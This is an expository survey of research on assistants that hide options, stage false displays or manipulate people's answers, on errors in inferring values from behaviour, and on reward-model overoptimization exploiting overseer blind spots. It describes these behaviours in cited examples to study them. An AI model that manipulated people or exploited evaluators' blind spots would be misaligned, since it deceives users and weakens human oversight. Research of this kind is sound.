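One reason for an assistant to interfere is that it knows something the person doesn't. Suppose a person asks which versions of a program are available, and only the assistant can tell which are compatible with the rest of the system. The best assistant in this game hides the incompatible versions. If three versions are available and one is compatible, a person choosing at random succeeds a third of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

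This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private knowledge or can effortlessly tell the person everything it knows. Real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to remain in practice. Whether filtering the list counts as interference also depends on the definition. Someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one, so filtering isn't interference if the definition covers the assistant's whole policy instead of each separate action. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant and the person can always achieve the best result without interference in this sense.

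The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine and watches which the person picks. Later it has to choose between the two types for the person, and the right choice earns 10 points. If both preferences are equally likely, a guess earns 5 points on average, while the false display loses at most the 1 point at stake in the first choice.

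The trick is unnecessary if both players can communicate freely, or if the person plays optimally, which here would mean using the choice between two similar computers as a code for their wider preference. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. This example is close to ordinary deception, because a person who trusts the screen believes that a graphics machine is available when it isn't.

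### The manual page

Human error creates a further incentive, even when neither player has private knowledge. Suppose a person has to choose between two flags (settings) for a computer command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better flag. Someone who reads the summary expects that flag to be worth 4.

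If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, their probability of choosing the better flag depends only on the difference in value:

| What the person reads | Difference in value | Probability of choosing the better flag | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 0.982 | 3.93 |
| Full page, large difference | 7 | 0.999 | 6.99 |
| Full page, small difference | 1 | 0.731 | 0.73 |

The full page is worth 3.86 on average, so a summary that hides how much the flags differ gains about 0.07. The gain comes from cases where the difference is small. In those cases, the modelled person reads that one flag is better but still picks the worse one 27% of the time. The summary makes the choice look more important, which reduces these errors.

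But a person who simply picks the better flag gains nothing from the hiding. The summary is worth 4 to them, and the full page is worth 4 on average, since it gives them 7 half the time and 1 otherwise. So in this example, the assistant may be exploiting the Boltzmann formula rather than a weakness of the person.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual page is easier to misread. That is plausible, but their formula doesn't include the length of the page. A single line giving both values would solve the problem if length were the cause, yet the formula predicts as many errors with that line as with the full page. People may also choose carelessly when little is at stake, which would fit the formula better. The researchers leave tests on people to future work.

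The best choice also depends on β:

| β | Value with summary | Value with full page | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.26 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 0.06 |
| Always picks the better flag | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Hiding information becomes beneficial when β reaches about 0.77, and the gain never exceeds about 0.09. An assistant that overestimated β could lose several times that much. Emmons and colleagues prove that giving full information is at least as good as hiding some of it whenever β is low enough. When β is high enough, hiding is better if the extra information only concerns how much better the best option is. Changing β has the same effect as rescaling the rewards, so for any β, some version of the example makes hiding worthwhile.

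### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees one quality of every product, while the assistant may see the other quality of some. The assistant can hide products so that the person can't choose them. Its best policy is to hide those with the lowest expected score on the quality the person can't see.

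The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant had no private information, hiding more products lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding. When it knew the second quality of two products, the best number to hide depended on how reliably the person chose. The averages for the two extremes can be worked out exactly:

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the best visible quality |
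|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Hiding one product helps even when the person chooses reliably, because it conveys something that only the assistant knows. The gain in the manual page example, by contrast, depends on human error. If the assistant could report the two qualities directly, a person who used them well would do at least as well with both products visible.

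If the person chooses at random, the assistant's best policy is to hide four products, which means it makes the decision itself. If it mistook a reliable person for a random chooser, it would still hide four, and that person would average 1.21 instead of the 1.33 they could have had without an assistant. The assistant would still share all of the person's goals, so the error would come entirely from its model of the person.

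## What a wrong human model does to value learning

The assistant that hid products knew what the person wanted but misjudged how they chose. When an assistant has to learn a person's values from their behaviour, misjudging how they choose makes it misjudge their values too. For example, if it assumes that a smoker who wants to quit is acting rationally, it concludes that they want cigarettes and buys them more.

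Researchers call this kind of learning inverse reinforcement learning. In their terms, a reward assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy describes what a person would do in each situation.

### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

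They prove that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, because some planner connects any reward to any behaviour. Suppose somebody buys a donut every day. Three explanations predict this equally well:

| Assumed planner | Assumed reward |
|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | Buying donuts is good |
| Always takes the worst action | Buying donuts is bad |
| Takes the same actions whatever the reward | Nothing matters |

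Observing the person more would not help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows the person's whole policy. The potential loss is also large, because whatever an assistant does, under some possible reward it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The explanations in the table contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic account is probably longer, because it also has to specify each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. Even if an observer found the realistic account, reversing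 both its planner and its reward would give an account of about the same length with opposite values.

The proof covers the short explanations and the reversed one, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the realistic account is longer is a conjecture, supported partly by evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational.

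An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people value or how they plan that don't come from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Examining how a person reasons might also help. A poker player who stays in the game may think she has the better hand and want the money, or think she has the worse hand and want to flatter her opponent by losing. Her reasoning could distinguish these cases even though her bet is the same, but someone would still have to work out what each part of it meant.

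Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. The theorem doesn't show that it fails, only that watching people more closely cannot confirm it.

### Overriding a person's values

An assistant can also change the behaviour it learns from. It might show people a manipulative advertisement, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann model this with an assistant that can either leave a person alone or make them pursue some other reward perfectly.

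Two explanations fit what the person does after being overridden. Either their values have not changed and they are now acting against them, or their values always favoured the new behaviour in this situation. The second is implausible, but the assistant chooses the person's new behaviour, so it can pick one that would be extremely valuable if that explanation were true.

Suppose a person left alone earns 20 points by their real values. The assistant can switch them to an easy goal that is worth 100 points under the implausible explanation and 19.5 by their real values. If it gives the implausible explanation a probability of 1%, overriding the person has an expected value of

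0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 19.5 ≈ 20.3

so the assistant overrides them. If the person is not fully rational, the assistant can gain even without this gamble, by making them pursue their real values perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their behaviour serves their own reward badly. The definition has no neutral baseline, so an assistant that merely fails to make someone more rational also counts as overriding them. Applying the definition also requires knowing the person's real reward, which cannot be inferred from their behaviour.

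### Which errors are harmless

Two rewards are equivalent for most purposes if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this equivalence to work out which errors in a model of a person are harmless when inferring that person's reward. An error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would with a reward equivalent to the person's own.

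A wrong β passes this test because changing β only rescales the reward. A program that assumes a β of 0.5 for someone whose β is 2 infers a reward four times too large, but the ranking doesn't change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this case in a broader result about people whose behaviour fits a reward near the real one. The loss grows with the square of the mismatch.

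*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wide class of models is not robust to errors in the discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. These models are also not robust to errors about how the person's actions change the world.

The reason is that a program can add certain bonuses to a reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. Give each state an arbitrary number Φ, and let γ be the discount factor. Each move then earns an extra

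γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole path, each Φ that the person collects on entering a state cancels when they leave it, but only for one value of γ. If the program assumes 0.9 and the right value is 0.99, each visit to a state leaves a penalty of 0.09 × Φ. With a Φ of 1,000, that is 90 points, enough to outweigh most ordinary rewards. With an error in γ of only 0.001, a Φ of 90,000 would have the same effect. The observed behaviour cannot rule out either value of Φ.

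Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of a person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### How fast the damage grows

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the human model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more.

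When actions can vary continuously, a nearly correct model of a person can, in the worst case, still lead the program to get that person's reward badly wrong. For any data and any divergence above zero, however small, there is a possible person who is that close to the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

In a version of their example, someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the program sees one setting, 0.9, and infers that the person wants high settings. Suppose that people who want low settings are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to land in a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is a trillionth wide, they still land there less than once in a thousand tries, and the divergence between the model and their behavior is only about 0.013. Anyone who knew about this habit would infer from the same 0.9 that the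 person wants low settings. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely because the habit has to match the exact data the program sees.

They then prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable never leads them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

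They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, but this bound can be too loose to use. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a real one of 0.8, the bound is 50, although the divergence could not exceed about 21 under those assumptions.

Their tests used simulated mazes and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. In the final test, they trained a program to imitate ten people playing the game, and a second program inferred the position of the landing pad from the imitated play. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching an off-centre pad. The inference improved steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitated policy. This is encouraging, but each change moved the model straight towards the correct one, which designers can't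 arrange unless they already know the correct model.

The two groups disagree partly because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward, which excludes the arbitrary bonuses. Hong's group also measures the plain distance between rewards, and Skalse and Abate object that this can mislead. A reward of 0.01 for turning left and 0 for turning right is very close to its reverse, yet the two lead to opposite actions.

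Both results can be correct. An error in the human model probably does limited damage when designers know the form of the reward and need only one number, such as the position of a landing pad. They can't count on that when the reward could be almost anything.

The type of error matters too. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a person's irrationality hurt inference far less when the program knew about it than when the program wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one maze, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead takes a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

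### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A program could try to learn people's biases along with their values. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this using demonstrations from several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a similar obstacle with users of AI systems. A system that only observes cannot distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one whose surroundings offer rewards on a different scale. The paper proposes altering users' rewards and watching how they respond, using techniques adapted from attacks on learning systems. The system would then have to influence people in order to learn about their biases.

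*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann rule but varies β from one response to another, so that feedback can count for less when a response is likely to trigger a bias. Lowering β for the whole situation would also discard good feedback on responses that avoid the bias.

Adjusting β cannot help if people's preferences can't be described by giving each option a single score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons, assigns such scores and is the Boltzmann rule for two options. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case where preferences run in a circle, with people choosing answer B over D 98% of the time, D over C 94% and C over B 64%. The best-fitting scores favour one group of answers, but people favour the other by a measure that gives extra weight to near-unanimous choices. A plain count of wins, weighted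 by how often each pair comes up, favours the same group as the scores, but only by 52% to 48%.

### Manipulating a person and decoding the answer

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example of an assistant that relies so heavily on its model of a person that it deliberately distorts the evidence. The person wants option 0, 1 or 2, each with equal probability. The assistant can gain some extra benefit by manipulating the person before asking which option they want. According to its model, a manipulated person adds one to their answer, with 2 becoming 0, so the assistant expects to recover the real preference by subtracting one.

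If the person wants option 1, the model predicts that they will answer 2, and the assistant correctly delivers 1 if they do. If manipulation doesn't affect their answer, they will say 1 and receive 0. If it shifts their answer in the other direction, they will say 0 and receive 2. In both of these cases, the assistant delivers the wrong option every time. The paper's text describes a person who stays truthful, while its decoding formula implies the opposite shift.

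| What the assistant does | Payoff if its model is right | Payoff if its model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulates, then decodes | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Asks honestly and follows the answer | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shuts down | 0 | 0 |

The assistant shares the person's goals throughout. Asking honestly works in both cases because it doesn't depend on how manipulation affects the answer.

If successful manipulation is worth V to the assistant, manipulating is the better choice when the probability that the model is right exceeds (4/3) / (V + 2/3). This threshold is 80% if V is 1 and 50% if V is 2. An assistant with a single fixed model doesn't doubt that model, so it manipulates for any gain.

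### Feedback on what the evaluator believed

Evaluators sometimes give feedback on what they wrongly believe happened. In OpenAI's robot experiment, people approved of a hand that only appeared to grasp an object because it blocked the camera's view. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed happened. If designers know that people thought the hand was grasping the object, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good and avoid rewarding the hand for blocking the view.

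Their method assumes that a person values a behaviour by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Designers have to know which features matter, how strongly each one is present in any behaviour, and how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present. The weights are unknown:

feedback = sum of (believed strength × weight)

real value = sum of (actual strength × weight)

In one example, a child scores four stories:

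| Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Four scores are enough to find the four weights, which are −2, 2, 1 and −1 in the order of the columns. The designers can then calculate the value of any other story from its actual features.

The method cannot always recover every weight. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who checks code and misses a security flaw. If the evaluator notices no such flaw in any sample, the feedback is consistent with any weight on security flaws, including a positive one that would reward them. Adding a sample in which the evaluator does notice a flaw lets the method recover the weight, even though the evaluator still misses the original flaw.

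Suppose working code is worth 1 and a flaw is worth −5. The evaluator misses a hidden flaw in working code and gives it a score of 1, the same as flawless code. A program that wrongly models the evaluator as having seen the flaw infers a weight of 0 for flaws. A program that correctly models the evaluator as having missed it infers nothing about flaws from that score, and if the evaluator then gives −4 to working code with an obvious flaw, it infers the correct weight of −5.

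Lang and Forré prove that designers can use a more general belief model in place of the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the person's values under the general model. But a more general model may leave more ambiguity. In one example, a person watches a robot hand press a button but sees the scene only from below, so they can't tell some mirror-image positions apart. A model that allows different rewards for those positions cannot recover the person's values unless designers add the assumption that the person doesn't care about the scene's orientation.

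For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large neural network as the features. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, designers could tell the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. The imitation would have to miss the same flaws the evaluator misses, so an optimizer with access to both versions of the network could search for flaws that only the more capable version detects.

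## Separating human blind spots from model artifacts

To separate an overseer's blind spots from model artifacts, let H(x) be the person's actual response to an output x, such as how strongly they approve of it, and let M(x) be the response that the overseer model predicts. The model's error is

e(x) = M(x) − H(x)

Suppose a search starts from an ordinary output x₀ and ends at x*, the output with the highest prediction. The predicted gain then splits into two parts:

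M(x*) − M(x₀) = [H(x*) − H(x₀)] + [e(x*) − e(x₀)]

The first bracket is the real gain and the second is the growth in error. The search depends only on their total, so it favours both outputs that people actually like and outputs that the model overrates, even if the model's errors average zero over all outputs.

H measures the person's response, not the quality of the output. If the person approves of a bad output, the gain in H is real but comes from a blind spot.

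### The best of a thousand candidates

As an illustration, suppose the real effects of candidate outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors independently follow the same curve. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 predictions averages √2 × 3.24, or about 4.6.

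Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for splitting this figure. When both curves have a mean of zero,

average real effect = predicted effect × Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(e))

The two variances are equal here, so half of the predicted effect, about 2.3, is real. With a million candidates, the best prediction averages 6.9 and the real effect averages 3.4. The real share stays the same at any search size, so a larger search increases both the artifact and the real effect on the person.

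A more accurate model changes the split. These are the averages for the best of 1,000 candidates:

| Standard deviation of the model's errors | Predicted effect | Real effect | Error | Chance that the real effect exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 27% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 95% |

Only about one candidate in 44 has a real effect above 2. As the overseer model improves, the predicted effect shrinks because selection picks up less model error, but the real effect grows and becomes more dependable. If the effect is a false belief, a better overseer model therefore makes deception more reliable.

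*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* provides some evidence for this. It compared image alterations optimized against two kinds of neural network. People more often chose the alterations made with the kind whose errors are more like human errors. But when the researchers tested each kind separately, the difference was too small to be reliable.

### Errors with heavy tails

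The fixed real share depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of the real effects and have a sufficiently heavier tail than they do, the average real effect of the selected outputs falls back to that of an unselected output as selection becomes stricter.

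A predicted effect is the sum of the real effect and the model's error. If both follow bell curves, a very high prediction most likely comes from both being fairly large. If the error has a heavy tail, one enormous error is the more likely cause, and an output with such an error can be selected even if it has no real effect.

In the next illustration, the heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and have the same standard deviation as the normal errors.

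| Model's errors | Candidates | Predicted effect | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 81 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching a thousand times as many candidates cuts the real effect by about 90% but raises the predicted effect almost tenfold.

A high correlation between the model and the person gives little protection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective a search can be before heavy-tailed errors may make it counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is roughly the top 14% of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

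Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which rate text. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found none extreme enough to cause the collapse they describe, but they could not search every possible text.

Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the real effects. In one of their examples, a model is exactly right about outputs with effects above 1 or below −1 and makes large, normally distributed errors about the rest. A demanding search selects almost entirely from the outputs that the model misjudges, so the real effect never gets far above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the stated assumptions lead to 1.)

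The real effect can even turn negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the real share when effects and errors follow bell curves but are correlated:

real share = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here *a* is the variance of the effects, *b* is the variance of the errors, and *c* is their covariance, which is negative if the model tends to overrate outputs that people dislike. If *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5, the share is −0.25. For every point of predicted approval, the person likes the selected output a quarter of a point less.

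### Moving away from the data

In these examples, the search picks from a fixed pool. A search that follows a gradient creates new outputs, and the gradient also has two parts:

gradient of M = gradient of H + gradient of e

Fitting a model keeps its errors small on outputs like those in the data, but does much less to control how the errors change in directions where the data hardly vary.

Suppose an output consists of 10,000 adjustable numbers and the person responds to only one of them, at a rate of 1. The model gets this rate right but wrongly predicts that the person also responds to each of the other 9,999 numbers at a rate of 0.02. A step of length 1 along the model's gradient raises the predicted response by 2.24 but the real response by only 0.45. Each mistaken rate is a fiftieth of the real one, but the gradient combines them all. If those 9,999 numbers barely vary among ordinary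 outputs, picking the ordinary output with the highest predicted response would hardly reveal the error.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they use a fitted model to design something. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), the optimizer starts from the best design in the data and repeatedly steps along the model's gradient. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) explains that a naive version fails because valid designs occupy only a narrow region of the possible inputs, and overestimates outside it lead the search to invalid, low-value designs. Staying close to the data does not fully solve the problem, because the data may contain few of the best designs, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out.

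Reinforcement learning, like gradients, can take the search outside the data. Each update starts from the behaviour that the last one produced, so the changes can build up. Picking the best of many samples keeps the search much closer to the system's original behaviour.

### Measuring overoptimization

In an early study, Gao and colleagues measured how the gap between predicted and real approval grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these comparisons, optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

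They measured how far optimization had moved the language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence between its new and original behaviour. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best of n samples: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score. The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the damage that builds up later, and both can differ between the two methods. With best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

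Larger proxy models had a smaller β for both methods. More data also helped, but proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the best gold score at a given distance.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because the real effect would then keep rising with the prediction. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that the errors depend on the real value of the answers.

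The main caveat is that the gold model is not a person and may share errors with the proxies, which would hide some artifacts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what they want. The curves therefore measure artifacts but can't reveal blind spots, because an answer that would have fooled the labellers would count as a success if the gold model had learned to score it highly.

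*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an earlier experiment that did use people. Researchers optimized summaries against a reward model to varying degrees and asked labellers to compare them with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

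Later work has mostly refined the measurements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far optimization can usefully go with a given amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log(number of comparisons), KL divergence)

Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimization brings little benefit and may do harm. More data helps only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range tested, raises the square root of their logarithm by just 40%.

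The formula fitted the best gold scores closely, explaining 97% to 99% of their variation when the comparisons contained no noise. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model instead of people. They cite a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

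### Trials on people

Only a trial on people can measure H. It should compare the optimized output x* with a control c that differs from the original by a similar amount but that nobody has optimized for the predicted effect. Transfer is then

[H(x*) − H(c)] / [M(x*) − M(c)]

A value of 1 means that people respond as strongly as the model predicts, and 0 means that the predicted effect is entirely an artifact. If the model predicts a strong effect, the results can fall into several patterns:

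| Response to the optimized output | Response to the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, as predicted | Little or none | A real effect, and a blind spot if the response is wrong |
| Little or none | Little or none | A model artifact |
| Weak, but in the predicted direction | Little or none | A small real effect that the model exaggerates |
| Strong | Equally strong | Any change of this size has the effect |

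The last pattern is the reason to use a control. In the first experiment of the image-manipulation study, 38 people briefly saw altered pictures and chose between two labels. For the controls, the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its size and most of its statistics but removed almost all of its effect on neural networks. People made more errors with the optimized alterations than with the controls. But the alterations were fairly large, so they may have caused errors just by covering important parts of the picture that the flipped versions left visible.

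A later experiment dealt with this by altering the same picture towards two different targets, for example a cat and a truck. In some blocks of trials, people were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Their answers shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. Blurring or damage to the picture couldn't explain the shift, because people saw the same pair for both questions. The drawback is that the question can seem meaningless when the picture shows something unrelated to either target, such as an omelette.

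The trial should exclude people whose responses the developers used to fit the model. If researchers test 1,000 outputs on a few people each and report only the highest score, chance will have inflated that score, so they need to test the top-scoring output again on new people.

Simulated participants are not a good substitute for human ones, because they add a second model with artifacts of its own. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared published human results with those of AI agents playing the participants. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the simulations got the direction right, they overestimated the size of the effect more often than they underestimated it.

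### Outputs on which rival models disagree

Trials are expensive, so it helps to choose outputs that will be informative. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, optimize pictures to make two models disagree. To find a picture that model A reads as a 3 and model B as a 7, the search maximizes a score such as

min(P_A(3), P_B(7))

The score is high only if both models are confident in conflicting predictions. At least one prediction must then be an artifact, and the researchers know this before they show the picture to anyone. People's responses then show which model is wrong, or whether both are.

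Ninety people judged such pictures along with ordinary ones. The pictures that researchers designed to make two standard classifiers disagree often looked meaningless to people, and in those cases both classifiers were wrong. Models that had also learned what typical pictures of each category look like predicted people's judgements better overall, but no model predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did.

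In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with four stronger classifiers already trained to resist small alterations. They searched for pictures without using gradients, and an image generator kept the pictures looking like objects. Sixty people chose between the two models' labels for each picture, with no time limit.

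| What predicted a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model on pictures optimized against it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same models on pictures optimized against other models | 64.6–72.0% |
| The majority choice of other people | 85.0–86.8% |

In the first row, none of the four models did better than the others. Their average had to be 50% because everyone had to side with one of two models. According to the researchers' simulations, a model that matched people's judgements would have scored about 86% to 88%. The models did no better on pictures that all ten viewers labelled the same way, so ambiguous pictures didn't cause the low scores.

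The second row shows that testing a model only on outputs optimized against other models misses many of its artifacts, and that an independent model has limits as a quick check. Seventeen other classifiers, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Comparing rival models also can't reveal an error they share, because their predictions will match. To test a suspected blind spot, developers could pair the overseer model with a rival that lacks the supposed weakness. If people give the wrong answer that the overseer model predicted, the blind spot is real.

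### More time or a warning

The effect in the first image experiment did not depend entirely on haste. In a version with unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs on 13.5% of the optimized pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Some of the effect may still have come from hidden details. Other effects may be real but disappear when people look more carefully.

A warning can test whether an error persists once people know about it. The thermometer owner would stop trusting the reading if warned that somebody had chosen it, but a person may know exactly how a visual illusion works and still see it. Researchers should give the same warning about the control outputs, because a warning can make people suspicious of everything. If people reject optimized and ordinary outputs equally often, they haven't learned to tell the two apart.

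An error that disappears when the overseer gets more time or a warning is still a blind spot under the conditions that produced it. Whether it threatens oversight depends on the conditions the overseer works under. Someone who approves hundreds of outputs an hour may never get the extra time, so a trial that allows unlimited viewing would underestimate the danger to their oversight.

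## Illusions found by differentiating through models of vision

Pictures are convenient for testing whether optimization finds a person's own errors, because researchers who build a picture know what it really shows and can ask viewers what they see.

Chandra and colleagues were inspired by a photograph of a striped dress that became famous in 2015. The dress was blue and black, and most viewers saw it that way, but about a third confidently described it as white and gold. That illusion arose by accident, and the researchers wanted to find new ones automatically by searching for pictures that a model of human vision gets wrong.

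### From a picture back to a scene

A picture mixes the colour of a surface with the colour of the light that falls on it. In a simplified example, three numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue, and the picture shows the light multiplied by the surface:

| Scene | Light | Surface | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey eraser in yellowish light | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) |
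| Yellow eraser in white light | (1, 1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) |

The two pictures are identical, so a viewer has to rely on what they expect. Someone who thinks white light is more common will conclude that the eraser is yellow, and will be wrong if the first scene is the real one.

The colour model of Chandra and colleagues makes this inference by Bayes' rule. Its prior for the light's colour temperature is centred on daylight, at 6,500 kelvin, with a standard deviation of 1,000 kelvin. Its prior for surface colours makes them all equally likely. The model renders a possible scene with a small graphics program and compares the result with the actual picture, allowing for a little random error in each pixel.

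### Differentiating through random samples

No program can check every possible scene, so the model draws random samples from the posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the possible scenes as a landscape with valleys where the probability is high. The program gives an imaginary particle a random push, follows its motion for a fixed time, records where it ends up as one sample, and then repeats the process from there. The particle spends more time in the valleys, so probable scenes appear more often among the samples.

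In simplified form, the program moves the particle by repeating two updates, where ε is a short time step:

velocity ← velocity + ε × slope of log p(scene | picture)

scene ← scene + ε × velocity

The picture affects the slope in the first line, so if the random pushes stay the same, a slight change to the picture moves every sample slightly. The optimizer can therefore work back through the updates to calculate how the inferred scene would change, even though the inference is random. The usual version of the method also accepts or rejects each sample to correct for the finite time step. This accept-or-reject decision has no useful gradient, so Chandra and colleagues left it out and accepted a small bias in the samples.

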